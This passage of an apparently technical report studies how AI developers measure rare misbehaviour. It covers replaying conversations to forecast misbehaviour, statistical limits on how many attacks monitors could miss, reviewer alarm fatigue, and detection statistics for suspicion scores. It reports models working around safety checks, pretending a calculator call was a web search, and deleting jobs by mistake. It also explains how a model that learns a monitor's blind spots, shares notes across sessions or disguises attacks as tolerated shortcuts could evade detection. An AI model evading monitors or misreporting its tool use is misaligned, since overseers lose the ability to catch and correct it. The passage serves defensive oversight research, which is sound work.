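Better models may partly explain the fall, but command-line sessions also became more common over the period. At the rates above, raising their share of messages from 10% to 50% would alone cut the average from 0.124 to 0.092. Tang and colleagues checked the shifts in the kinds of episode separately for each setting, and the directions stayed the same. But they caution that they cannot separate their trends over time from changes in both the models and the mix of sessions.

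Their measure also depends on how closely people are watching. The log contains no objection if a developer silently fixes an agent's mistake or never notices it. If developers came to trust their agents and checked less, the measured rate would fall even though the agents behaved just as before. Human review has the same weakness when reviewers grow used to a certain kind of flag.

### Replaying past conversations

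An operator can hold the traffic fixed by taking real conversations with the previous model, deleting the last response in each, and having the new model write a replacement. An automatic grader then checks the old and new responses for misbehaviour. Because the requests and the grading standard are the same for both models, changes in traffic or in the monitor can't explain a difference in how often they misbehave, but a difference in propensity rather than capability still could.

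OpenAI calls this deployment simulation and uses it to forecast how often a model will misbehave after release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested it on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. They tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour, from hateful content to lying about the use of tools. For each category, they froze the grader's instructions, estimated a rate from the replayed conversations, and later ran the same grader on real traffic from the new model. For GPT-5.4, the latest of the four models, they froze their forecasts before anyone on the team had looked at the real rates, although they had improved the method after the release.

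Deployment simulation did well at predicting the direction of large changes. The researchers compared it with OpenAI's existing test, a set of difficult prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. They used 27 cases, covering nine categories of disallowed content over three changes of model. In the 13 cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, deployment simulation predicted the direction correctly 12 times (92%) and the difficult prompts 7 times (54%). Over all 27 cases, the gap was smaller, with 20 correct predictions for deployment simulation and 16 for the difficult prompts.

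The gap is partly due to extremist content, which accounts for three of the older test's six misses. The difficult prompts used in that test produced a measured failure rate of zero for every model, so the test could not predict the direction of a change. On the other ten large changes, deployment simulation was right nine times and the difficult prompts were right seven times. The problem with extremist content is still a real disadvantage, because real extremist outputs became almost six times as common between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 and the difficult prompts did not detect the increase.

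Forecasting the actual rate was harder. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a typical error of a factor of 1.5 across the GPT-5 releases. If the true rate was 10 per 100,000 messages, a typical forecast was about 7 or 15. Many rates barely change from one model to the next, so a forecaster can also do well by assuming that nothing will change. For GPT-5.4, deployment simulation beat that assumption in 11 of the 20 categories and lost in 9. On the overall score the team chose in advance, it showed no improvement (p = 0.66).

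The method did better where rates changed a lot. It beat the no-change assumption in 8 of the 11 categories whose rate moved by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. This fits the method's purpose, since developers most need to foresee large changes. But nobody knows before release which categories will change that much, so a developer has to decide whether to believe a forecast of a large rise without that information.

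The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic while acting as though it had searched the web. Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The previous model's rate was 11.0, so a forecast of no change would have been too low by a factor of only about three.

To find the source of such errors, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. Because the model and the requests were the same, any gap between the replayed and real rates had to come from the artificial set-up. For the largest forecast errors, the set-up accounted for most of the error. The researchers calculated that with a perfectly realistic set-up, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5. They suspect the main cause was a difference, since corrected,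 between the software that generated the test responses and the software in the live product. This is encouraging for the method, but the improvement still needs to be tested on a later release.

The source of the conversations mattered less than Transluce's results might suggest. When the researchers replaced recent ChatGPT traffic with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, the average error grew from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. Outside auditors could therefore make a rough forecast without a company's private records, at least for chat. Transluce measured misbehaviour in the separate work of two groups of people, whereas this experiment compared forecasts for the same product.

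Williams and colleagues also tracked weekly rates within each deployment, while the model's weights stayed the same. In the typical category, rates varied more within a deployment than between successive models, although the change of model mattered more in the categories that changed most. During each deployment, OpenAI also updated the instructions that accompany every conversation and made other adjustments. Some of the weekly variation may therefore reflect changes in what the model could do, and some may reflect changes in what users asked for. The weekly rates alone are not enough to separate the two.

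### More capability, fewer flags

OpenAI's comparison of GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on its employees' coding tasks was also a replay. Both models worked in the same simulated environment, so an unrealistic detail was likely to affect both. On 54,218 tasks, OpenAI reported 34 flags for severe misbehaviour for Astra and 73 for Sol. Flags for milder misbehaviour also fell, from 19.5% of tasks with Sol to 13.6% with Astra, although Astra received more flags for searching for login credentials.

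Astra is nonetheless the more capable attacker. It was the first OpenAI model to reach the company's highest level of cybersecurity capability. A reader who measured attack capability by severe flags would have concluded that it had halved.

The equation allows two main explanations, and both may be partly right. Astra may attempt less of this behaviour, as its results on several other tests suggest. The monitor may also catch less of it, because Astra's chain of thought reveals less. For lower recall to explain the whole drop, recall on Astra would have to be about 47% of recall on Sol, for example 0.37 instead of 0.8. Astra also showed signs of suspecting a test more often than Sol did, but excluding the tasks where either model showed these signs made little difference to the gap.

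At the previous release, capability and misbehaviour had both risen. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 was a meaningful step up in cybersecurity capability and, in separate tests of coding work, was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended. Capability rose again at the next release, but misbehaviour fell, judging by the flags. Two releases are a small sample, but they are enough to show that severe flags don't reliably rise with capability, even when a company holds the tasks fixed.

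### When only the tools are new

An operator could also replay the same conversations through the same model, once with its old tools and once with its new ones, and score both runs with the same grader. Any difference beyond chance would then come from the tools. This would directly test for changes that a release-by-release comparison misses.

Williams and colleagues tested switching from one model to another, and they warn that their results are not evidence about sudden changes in a model's capabilities. The old conversations come from people who knew what the old system could do. If it had no browser, few of them will have asked it to compare prices on ten websites. Replaying last month's requests can show how the model handles them differently with a browser, but it can't show what people will ask for next month.

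A more complete comparison would replay conversations from before and after the change, each with both sets of tools. With invented flag rates per 100,000 conversations, the result might look like this:

| | Old tools | New tools |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations from before the change | 10 | 14 |
| Conversations from after the change | 16 | 25 |

The flag rate has risen by 15, from 10 to 25. The new tools add 4 flags on the old requests, the new requests add 6 with the old tools, and the other 5 appear only when the new requests are run with the new tools. Without the replays, the operator would see only the total rise and could not divide it up. The division would be imperfect, because some of the new requests make no sense without the new tools, and the operator would have to wait until the tools had been in use for a while to make it.

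Simulating the tools is also difficult. A company cannot safely let a replayed agent delete real files or send real emails, so OpenAI has a second model make up the tools' responses. In a test on about 120,000 trajectories from employees' coding agents, another model tried to tell replayed work from real work. At first it mistook the replay for the real thing in only 11.6% of pairs. That rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would give, once the simulator had access to the original conversation, a copy of the code, a database of past tool responses and read-only versions of network services. A new tool has no past responses in the database and no uses in the original conversation. A tool that cannot do damage, such as a calculator, could run for real.

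OpenAI came close to this kind of comparison when it ran Astra in both the software for its dots and the software for Codex, its coding agent. On a set of difficult workplace tasks, severe misbehaviour was similarly rare in both, at 0.84% for dots and slightly more for Codex. But the tasks were designed tests, not replayed conversations, and the agents followed different rules about when to ask for a user's approval. The comparison therefore couldn't separate the effects of the rules from those of the tools, and a stricter rule could have hidden the effect of a riskier tool.

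Two limits would remain even with perfect simulation. OpenAI's experiments could not measure behaviour rarer than about one in 200,000 messages, and real attacks may be rarer than that. The published forecasts also replayed only one response per conversation. Many gains from memory or longer working time would build up over dozens of steps and mostly not show up in a single response.

Scoring replayed tasks for success would track capability better than scoring them for misbehaviour. OpenAI notes that the method can estimate any property of a model in use. If an agent completed 60% of last month's coding tasks with its old tools and 72% with its new ones, its effective capability at that work would have risen, regardless of its propensity to attack. The operator could learn this before switching the new tools on. But the result would cover only the skills that ordinary work requires, and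 ordinary work rarely requires attack skills such as hiding a weakness in a user's code.

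## How many attacks can go unseen when none is detected

Anthropic reported that its monitoring of Claude Mythos 5.1 inside the company found no overtly malicious actions, no sandbagging (deliberately poor work) and no long-running deception. It did find the model working around safety checks to finish users' tasks, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses. Finding no attacks puts an upper limit on how many there could have been, but doesn't show that there were none. The limit depends mainly on how likely the monitoring was to catch each attack.

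### The rule of three

Suppose a monitor reads every trajectory and never misses an attack. If each trajectory has the same small probability p of being an attack, independently of the others, the chance that n trajectories contain no attack is (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−np). This chance falls to 5% when np reaches −ln 0.05, which is 2.996. A rate above about 3/n would therefore have produced at least one attack more than 95% of the time, so the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 10,000 trajectories without an attack, the limit is about 3 in 10,000.

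The true rate could be anywhere between zero and 3/n, so the limit is not an estimate of it. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) give an example from code security in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to write code that takes the same time to compare secret values whatever the values are. The model fails when it writes an ordinary equality test, because that test's running time can leak information about the secret. In 2,000 attempts each, the original model and the retrained one typically produced no failures. By the rule of three, either model's failure rate could have been as high as 0.15%, so 2,000 attempts couldn't show whether the training had helped. The training had helped, but the researchers needed a few hundred thousand attempts to show it.

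The rule also holds only if the trials are independent. If 10,000 trajectories come from 100 projects, and a model that attacks in one trajectory tends to attack throughout the project, the effective number of trials is closer to 100, which raises the limit from 0.03% to about 3%.

### When the monitor misses some attacks

A monitor with coverage c and recall r flags an attack with probability cr. Out of A attacks, it flags Acr on average, and the chance that it flags none is about e^(−Acr). Setting that chance to 5% gives an upper limit of A ≈ 3/(cr).

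This formula doesn't include the number of trajectories. A company with a hundred times as much traffic and no detections can claim an attack rate a hundred times lower, but it could have missed just as many attacks.

| Coverage | Recall | Chance of flagging an attack | Upper limit on attacks | Limit as a share of 1 million trajectories | Limit as a share of 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
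| 100% | 0.9 | 0.9 | 3.3 | 1 in 300,000 | 1 in 30 million |
| 80% | 0.75 | 0.6 | 5 | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 20 million |
| 25% | 0.5 | 0.125 | 24 | 1 in 42,000 | 1 in 4.2 million |
| 0.2% | 0.5 | 0.001 | 3,000 | 1 in 333 | 1 in 33,000 |

The last row uses the sampling rate that *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* gives for some of Anthropic's internal traffic, although Anthropic samples single calls and the table counts whole trajectories. Even a rate of one in 33,000 allows 3,000 attacks, and that count matters more than the rate if a single successful attack could do serious damage.

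Strictly, 3/(cr) limits the expected number of attacks, which is the underlying rate multiplied by the traffic. The number that actually happened has a tighter limit when detection is good. With full coverage and a recall of 0.9, the chance of missing both of two attacks is 1%, so even two attacks are unlikely to have gone unseen. When cr is small, the two limits are nearly the same.

The formula has to use the coverage of attacks, which can be far lower than overall coverage, as it was for Anthropic's hacking tests.

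Recall must also cover the whole path from the attack to a person who recognises it. In April, Anthropic tested the second stage of its monitoring, which filters the first monitor's flags, by adding five transcripts from a red-team exercise to a day of traffic. The second stage let four of the five through, but with so few transcripts, the 95% lower limit on the true share is only 34%. Earlier, in real traffic, Mythos Preview had twice deleted large numbers of computing jobs by mistake. The first monitor flagged both incidents, but the second stage passed neither on to researchers. Anthropic thinks this was probably because the filter concentrates on the company's most serious risk scenarios.

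A rise in attack capability can raise the limit on unseen attacks even when monitoring still detects none. Suppose a company measured recall at 0.9 in spring and has detected no attacks since. If the model has become better at concealment and recall has fallen to 0.09, the limit has risen from about 3 to about 33. The company would have to measure recall again to find this out.

### Nine attacks among ten thousand flags

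A monitor can flag an attack without anyone at the company learning of it, because the flag may be one of thousands. Intrusion detection, the branch of computer security that searches system records for break-ins, had this problem long before AI agents existed. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson) describes a hypothetical small network that each day produces a million records and suffers two intrusions. Each intrusion affects ten records, so only 2 in 100,000 records are part of an intrusion.

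If the detector recognises every one of these records and raises a false alarm on only 1 in 100,000 of the others, a third of its alarms are still false. At a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, about 98% are false. Missing more intrusions makes much less difference. At the lower false-alarm rate, cutting the detection rate from 100% to 70% reduces the share of real alarms from 66% to 58%. Axelsson concluded that the false-alarm rate is what limits such a system. People tend to overlook this because they judge an alarm by the detector's accuracy and forget how rare intrusions are, an error known as the base-rate fallacy.

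AI monitoring has the same problem on a larger scale. Suppose 10 of 10 million trajectories are attacks, and a monitor has a recall of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. It would flag 9 attacks and about 10,000 harmless trajectories, so fewer than one flag in 1,000 would be an attack. For half the flags to be attacks, the false-positive rate would have to be about one in a million. In April, Anthropic's two monitors each flagged about 1% of the internal traffic they read, and nearly all of the flagged traffic was presumably harmless. At that rate, a monitor that caught the same 9 attacks would flag about 100,000 of the 10 million trajectories.

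If "none detected" means that reviewers confirmed no attacks, the number that could have gone unseen depends on how many flags they read. Suppose they have time to read 50 of the 10,009 flags, chosen at random. A flagged attack then has a 0.5% chance of being read, and an attack has a 0.45% chance of being both flagged and read. If the reviewers find nothing, there could have been up to about 670 attacks, compared with 3 if they had read every flag.

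A second filter can lower the limit a great deal. Anthropic's second filter removes 95% of the first monitor's flags. If a filter removed 95% of the 10,000 false flags and kept 80% of the real ones, as in the test with five transcripts, about 507 flags would remain, 7 of them attacks. Reading a random 50 of these would lower the limit to about 42. Ranking the flags by severity would lower it further if attacks rank near the top.

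Reviewers also get tired of false alarms. Axelsson found no experiments on this in computer security but cites research on the control rooms of power stations, paper mills and large ships. That research suggests that most operators have stopped trusting an alarm by the time half of its warnings are false. With one real attack per thousand flags, 99.9% of an AI monitor's flags are false. Reviewers who have dismissed the last 900 flags may well dismiss the next one too, even if it is a real attack. This would lower recall further, and tests of the monitor alone could not measure the loss.

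### How many detections it takes to see a doubling

When reviewers do confirm some attacks, a company can test whether the rate has changed. Suppose it expects 9 confirmed attacks per quarter, based on long experience, and treats 15 or more as a warning. At the old rate, chance alone produces 15 or more in about 4% of quarters. If the rate doubles to 18, the count reaches 15 about 79% of the time. Statisticians commonly accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and ask for an 80% chance of detecting a real change. By this standard, a company needs about 9 expected detections at the old rate to detect a doubling.

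That figure assumes the company knows the old rate. If it estimates the rate from one earlier period of the same length, the earlier count also varies by chance, so the company needs about 18 expected detections in the first period and, if the rate doubles, 36 in the second.

It may take many attacks to produce these detections. With 10 attacks a month and a 50% chance of detecting each one, a company expects 9 detections in just under two months. With a 0.1% chance, it expects one detection every 100 months, so 9 would take 75 years.

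Counting unreviewed flags doesn't solve this problem. In the example with 9 real flags and 10,000 false ones, the total varies by about 100 from chance alone. To meet the same standard, the company would need about 250 additional flags. For attacks alone to produce that many, they would have to become almost 29 times as common. Even then, the result would be convincing only if the false-positive rate had stayed constant to within a percent or two.

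A company that has detected no attacks may still detect none after a large rise in attacks. Suppose it has a 0.1% chance of detecting each attack, and attacks increase from 100 a month to 1,000. The chance of detecting none in a month falls from 90% to 37%. Working out how soon the company would notice a sustained rise requires a separate calculation, because it can check its records repeatedly.

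### The chance of catching a persistent attacker

A monitor is more likely to flag a model that attacks repeatedly. If each attempt independently has probability cr of being flagged, the chance of flagging at least one of k attempts is 1 − (1 − cr)ᵏ. For ten attempts, this is 99.9% when cr is 0.5 but only 1% when cr is 0.001. When cr is small, a 95% chance of at least one flag takes about 3/(cr) attempts, by the rule of three.

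Anthropic relied on this kind of reasoning in its April risk update on Mythos Preview. It judged that its monitors would flag most kinds of attack by a coding agent, that the model couldn't reliably exploit the gaps in monitoring, and that if the model did attack, it would probably do so more than once. If so, monitoring would probably produce evidence of serious misconduct, and Anthropic could respond to any threat it could recover from.

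The claim about repeated attacks has a short mathematical argument behind it. Suppose the model has n good opportunities and attacks at each one independently with probability p. The chance of exactly one attack is highest when p = 1/n, and even then it is only (1 − 1/n)^(n−1). That is 44% for three opportunities and approaches 37% as n grows. With three or more opportunities, it is therefore more likely than not that the model either never attacks or attacks at least twice. (Anthropic's printed formula omits a "1 −", but its percentages are correct.)

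A model that attacks once may still be more likely not to attack again. If a model has a large number of opportunities, n, and attacks independently at each with probability 1/n, the chances are about 37% for no attacks, 37% for exactly one and 26% for two or more. Among the cases with at least one attack, 58% have only one. Repeat attacks make up the majority of these cases only when the expected number of attacks exceeds about 1.26.

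Anthropic's better argument is that a model is unlikely to tune its attack probability so precisely. If the expected number of attacks could be anything up to 1,000, with every order of magnitude equally plausible, a model that attacks would make exactly one attack in only about 13% of cases. Anthropic makes an exception for attacks that remove the need for others, for example by changing the model's weights or prompts so that later copies don't attack.

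The larger problem is that misses may be correlated. If a company reads all its traffic and tests show a recall of 0.5, the monitor might have an even chance of catching each attack, independently of the others. A model that attacks ten times would then have a 99.9% chance of being flagged at least once. But the monitor might instead always flag half of all attack methods and never flag the other half. A model that picks one method at random and keeps to it would then have a 50% chance of being flagged, however many times it attacks, and a model that can tell which methods the monitor misses could avoid detection entirely.

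Anthropic's tests suggest that detection varies this much. Its current monitor flagged all the synthetic transcripts of dangerous or scheming behaviour, but almost none of the attacks that used the best strategy a human tester found. An average over these results would not predict how often the monitor would catch a particular attacker. It would be more useful to report recall for each method and use the lowest figure in the formula.

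Anthropic argues that Mythos Preview was unlikely to find those weaknesses. The model had no feedback from the monitor to learn from, and when asked to guess the most important weaknesses, it didn't name the ones Anthropic knew about. Anthropic therefore assumed the model wouldn't deliberately exploit the gaps in monitoring coverage, and treated them as similar to a fixed reduction in recall. It acknowledged that its safeguards depend partly on secrecy and would work less well if a competent person or an earlier model had passed on the details.

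This was a reasonable case for the model Anthropic had in April. But finding a monitor's weaknesses is part of attack capability, so the argument assumes that the capability the company is trying to track is low. The argument can also fail without any change to the model's weights. An agent with a memory that lasts between sessions could record what worked, and agents that share notes could all use the same method. The monitor's misses would then be correlated across thousands of trajectories, and detecting nothing in any of them would be much weaker evidence than the formula implies.

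thezvi makes a different objection to the version of the argument in Anthropic's August report, which holds that a model would have to think so much about an attack that a monitor would catch it at least once. The attack has to look different from misbehaviour that the company already sees and tolerates. A monitor might flag a model for disabling a check, and a reviewer might file it with the many other cases of an impatient agent taking a shortcut. The monitor would have done its job, but nobody would have learned that the model was attacking.

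### Estimating rates too low to count

Counting bad responses uses very little of the information in a test. If a model behaves well on a prompt, the count stays the same whether the chance of bad behaviour was one in ten or one in ten billion. Two recent methods measure these chances and extrapolate from them.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start with a modest set of prompts and estimate each one's "elicitation probability", the chance that the model's response will show a given behaviour. They either sample many responses or calculate the probability of a particular response from the model's token probabilities. Small chances add up over the many prompts a model receives in deployment, so if each of 100,000 prompts has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing the behaviour, the chance that at least one does is 63%.

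Most of the risk usually comes from the few most dangerous prompts, and a larger deployment will contain worse ones than any in the test. Jones and colleagues predict how much worse using extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with rare maxima such as record floods. They convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p). Among the highest scores, the logarithm of the fraction of prompts above a given score tends to fall linearly as that score rises. They fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend it to predict, for example, the highest score among 100,000 prompts from a test of 1,000.

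In a test on requests for information about dangerous chemical and biological substances, the method's forecasts of the worst prompt's probability came within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. Among forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% came that close. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores.

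In an experiment closer to the question of attacks, the researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet generate 100,000 sets of instructions for an AI assistant. Working under these instructions, the same model then answered multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. Using only samples in which no instructions had made the misaligned answer the more likely choice, the researchers forecast how often such instructions would appear in a larger sample. Their forecasts were typically off by a factor of about 11, which is a large error, but the simpler method was typically off by a factor of more than 10,000, and a plain count would have given zero.

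The forecasts assume that the test prompts come from the same source as the prompts in deployment. This assumption fails when users adapt to the model or give it new kinds of work, or when operators connect a new tool. A small test set may also not reach the range where the relationship becomes a straight line, and with only ten points, one unusual prompt can tilt the line. Jones and colleagues tested extrapolations of up to three orders of magnitude, so a forecast for billions of prompts would go well beyond their evidence. They suggest that a company could also use the method after release, by tracking the highest elicitation probability in current traffic. This would warn the company how close the model is to some behaviour, whereas a monitor that detects only the behaviour itself would give no advance warning.

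The other approach is to make the behaviour more common, measure it and work back to an estimate of its original rate. Reichherzer and colleagues' method, ALE, needs two versions of a model, one from before and one from after training that made a failure rarer. The two versions assign different probabilities to the next token, and ALE treats this difference as a direction from the original version to the safer one. Moving back by the full difference turns the safer version into the original, and moving further produces artificial models that fail more and more often.

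The procedure has three steps:

1. Amplify. Generate text from a range of these artificial models.
2. Locate. Find a point where failures are common but the logarithm of their rate is still rising in a straight line. ALE estimates this from how far each artificial model's output has moved from the original's, so nobody has to label failures at this stage.
3. Estimate. Draw about 1,000 responses at that point and label them. The share that fail gives the height of the line. The token probabilities of the failed responses give its slope, because they show how quickly each failure becomes less likely as the amplification decreases.

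In the example with secret codes, the chosen point was 5.5 steps from the safer model, and 124 of 1,024 responses (12.1%) failed. If each step back toward the safer model cut the failure rate by a factor of five (an invented figure), the safer model would fail about 1.7 times in 100,000. A test of 1,000 ordinary responses would almost certainly show no failures.

Reichherzer and colleagues compared ALE with direct counts for 41 failure rates, some as low as a few in 100,000. In 37 cases the estimate was within a factor of three of the direct count. One of the worst errors was an estimate of about an eighth of the true rate. Underestimates are dangerous because they make a model seem safer than it is.

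ALE assumes that the line stays straight down to the rate of interest. The researchers check this with a second estimate, which uses the same responses but doesn't need a straight line. It weights each failure by how likely the safer model is to write it. But this estimate can only use the kinds of failure that the amplified model produces. In one coding task, none of the safer model's failing programs appeared among the amplified model's failures, and the second estimate was about 77 times too low, while ALE's main estimate was 31% too high.

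The evidence comes from one small model, fixed prompts and short pieces of code. An attack by an agent can take hundreds of steps, and an amplified model might attack more crudely than the real one would, if the real one attacked at all. ALE also requires the token probabilities of both versions, which a developer has but most outside auditors of closed models don't. It takes its direction from a change in the weights, but better elicitation after deployment can make a model more capable without changing its weights. A developer could repeat the measurement with the new tools attached and compare the rate with the earlier one, but nobody has yet shown that this works for agents.

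### Limits from software reliability

Engineers faced the same problem when computers began to fly aircraft. A common target for the most critical systems is no more than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that a system meets this target takes 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Running 1,000 copies in parallel would still take about 340 years.

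Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, concluded that no practical amount of testing could establish such a low failure rate. They also rejected the popular approach of having separate teams write several versions of a program and letting the versions vote. If versions failed independently, three programs that each failed once in 1,000 hours would all fail together only once in a billion hours. But the programs might contain the same mistakes, and testing for independence at such low rates would take as long as testing the finished system. A company that runs three monitors over the same trajectories has the same problem, particularly if all three are built on similar models.

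Littlewood and Strigini (1993) show in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that if a person starts by treating every failure rate as equally plausible, t hours without a failure give only an even chance of another t hours without one. A much more optimistic conclusion requires other evidence, such as knowledge of how engineers built the system.

Their calculation can be extended to a monitor that misses attacks. After a year with no detections, the chance that the next year will contain no attacks, seen or unseen, is cr/(1 + cr). This chance is one in two with perfect detection, one in three when cr is 0.5, and about one in 1,000 when cr is 0.001. The starting assumption is very pessimistic, and a company with good evidence that its model has no inclination to attack can reasonably start with a more favourable one. But if cr is 0.001, almost all of the company's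 confidence would come from that other evidence, because a year without detections adds so little.

AI companies have far more data to work with than aircraft engineers do. Anthropic could scan 481 million transcripts in a single investigation, so a billion trajectories is realistic. But an engineer testing flight software can generally tell when it has failed, whereas an AI model may choose when to attack and try to hide the attack.

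Reliability testing also assumes that the system stays the same. If engineers change the program, test hours from before the change no longer count in full. The same applies when operators give an agent a new tool or a larger computing budget. Suppose a company has monitored 10 million trajectories with a 50% chance of detecting each attack, and has found none. The upper limit on the attack rate is about 1 in 1.7 million. If only 200,000 of those trajectories came after operators added the latest tool, the upper limit for the current agent is about 1 in 33,000, assuming the tool hasn't made its attacks harder to detect.

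## Changes in the distribution of suspicion scores

Counting flags discards most of what a monitor records. With a threshold of 70 on a scale from 0 to 100, trajectories that score 12 and 69 both count as "not flagged". If the scores of a model's riskier actions rose from about 30 to about 60, the flag rate would stay the same, but the full set of scores would show the change.

Scores also carry more information than yes-or-no verdicts. In *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (Storf, Barton-Cooper and colleagues, 2026), monitors rated records of agents' work in whole numbers from 1 to 10. At low false-positive rates, these scores worked significantly better than yes-or-no verdicts.

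Using low suspicion scores to forecast rare high ones would mainly predict how often harmless work will look very suspicious, because each score is a monitor's rating of finished work. Similar forecasts have succeeded when they started from the chance that the model itself will misbehave. Jones and colleagues made such forecasts from elicitation probabilities. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), risk estimates for 30% of a set of 7,725 queries gave a good approximation of the worst risks among the other 70%.

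### Four ways to compare two periods

Suppose a company wants to compare the scores from May with those from June.

- The mean responds to every score, so it picks up a small shift in all of them. It barely responds to a large shift in a few.
- A quantile is the score below which a given share of trajectories falls. The median shows what happens to typical work, and the 99.9th percentile shows what happens near the top. Neither responds much to changes elsewhere.
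- The Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance is the largest gap between the two months in the share of trajectories at or below any given score. If 90% of trajectories scored 40 or less in May and 86% did in June, and no other score shows a bigger gap, the distance is 0.04. It can pick up a change anywhere in the distribution, but it is poor at picking up changes that affect few trajectories.
- A likelihood ratio is the number of times more common a score is among attacks than in ordinary work. Combining the ratios for all trajectories shows whether a mixture with some attacks fits June better than ordinary work alone. This gives extra weight to the most telling scores, but the company has to know what attack scores look like.

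If a company knows both distributions exactly, no test does better than the likelihood ratio test. *Optimal Detection For Sparse Mixtures* (Cai and Wu, 2012) starts from this classical result. In practice, a company has few or no real attacks from which to learn the distribution of attack scores.

### One attack per 100,000 trajectories

Let F₀ be the distribution of scores for ordinary trajectories and F₁ the distribution for attacks. If a fraction p of trajectories are attacks, the monitor's scores follow the mixture (1 − p)F₀ + pF₁. Suppose p is 0.00001 and attacks score 50 points higher than ordinary trajectories on average. The attacks then raise the mean by 0.00001 × 50, or 0.0005 points. If one in 1,000 ordinary trajectories scored one point higher than before, the mean would rise by about 0.001 points, twice as much.

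To meet the usual standard of an 80% chance of detection and a 5% risk of a false alarm, a company needs the change to be about 2.5 times the typical chance variation. If ordinary scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, the company needs about 5.6 billion trajectories to meet this standard using the mean.

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance does even worse. Attacks make up only 0.00001 of trajectories, so they can't shift the distance by more than that, even if every attack outscores all ordinary work. In a sample of n trajectories, chance alone produces a distance above 1.36/√n about 5% of the time. This threshold falls to 0.00001 only when n is about 18 billion, so the test needs roughly 20 billion trajectories. A company with 10 million a month would need more than 150 years to collect them. These figures assume that the company knows the ordinary distribution exactly. If it estimates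 the distribution from an earlier period of equal length, it needs about twice as many trajectories in each period.

Counting only the scores above a high threshold works much better, because it leaves out most of the variation in ordinary work. With recall r and false-positive rate f, as in the flag-rate equation, attacks add npr flags to roughly nf ordinary ones. The ordinary count varies by about √(nf), so detection takes about 6.25f/(pr)² trajectories.

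| False-positive rate | Recall | Trajectories needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.9 | 77 million |
| 0.00001 | 0.9 | 770,000 |
| 0.00001 | 0.3 | 7 million |
| 0.00001 | 0.09 | 77 million |

The approximation is slightly optimistic for the second row, where the company expects only about eight ordinary flags. An exact calculation gives about a million.

A low false-positive rate also makes the result less sensitive to errors in the baseline. At a rate of 0.001, attacks increase flags by 0.9%, so a 1% rise in false positives would look about the same. At 0.00001, attacks increase flags by 90%.

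Recall usually falls as the threshold rises, which offsets some of the benefit of fewer false positives. Suppose the scores of attacks and non-attacks each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 points, and attacks average 50 points more. Raising the threshold enough to cut the false-positive rate from 0.001 to 0.00001 reduces recall from 60% to 18%. The number of trajectories needed falls about ninefold, from 176 million to 20 million, whereas it would have fallen a hundredfold if recall had stayed constant. If the same change reduced recall by more than a factor of ten, it would make detection harder.

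### Higher criticism and the detection boundary

A company that doesn't know what suspicion scores attacks receive can't work out the best threshold in advance. Statisticians have studied this problem as the detection of sparse mixtures, in which a small, unknown fraction of measurements comes from a different distribution.

*Higher Criticism for Detecting Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures* (Donoho and Jin, 2004) describes a test that tries a range of thresholds. It is based on a story by the statistician John Tukey, in which a young researcher runs 250 tests and reports that 11 are significant at the 5% level. A senior colleague points out that chance alone would produce 12.5. Tukey proposed dividing the difference between the observed and expected numbers by its typical chance variation, which here gives −0.43. Donoho and Jin repeat the calculation at every significance level up to some limit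 and call the largest result the higher criticism statistic.

For suspicion scores, the procedure has three steps:

1. Use past ordinary work to estimate the share of trajectories that should score above each possible threshold.
2. Subtract the expected number above each threshold from the observed number, and divide by the typical chance variation.
3. Take the largest result and compare it with what the same search would find in ordinary work alone.

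Searching all thresholds requires stronger evidence, because one of them may show an excess by chance. A later review, *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (Donoho and Jin, 2014), reports simulations in which a slightly modified version of the statistic had to exceed about 3.3 for significance at the 5% level. With a single threshold chosen in advance, the statistic has to exceed only 1.6. By a rough calculation, the search can need up to three times as many trajectories as a count at the best threshold, but this is a small disadvantage compared with choosing a threshold that the attacks don't reach.

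The theory also sets a limit on what any test can do. The statistician Yuri Ingster worked it out for bell-shaped scores, with p = n^(−β) and attacks that score √(2s ln n) standard deviations higher than ordinary work. Here β measures how rare the attacks are, and s measures how much they stand out. The detection boundary is

- s = β − ½, for β between ½ and ¾
- s = (1 − √(1 − β))², for β between ¾ and 1.

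As the sample grows, the best test becomes almost perfect above this boundary, but no test does better than guessing below it. Donoho and Jin proved that higher criticism succeeds everywhere above the boundary, even when β and s are unknown.

For one attack per 100,000 trajectories, the boundary gives these figures:

| Trajectories | Expected attacks | Smallest detectable gap, in standard deviations |
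|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 10 | 3.1 |
| 10 million | 100 | 2.6 |
| 100 million | 1,000 | 2.1 |
| 1 billion | 10,000 | 1.5 |

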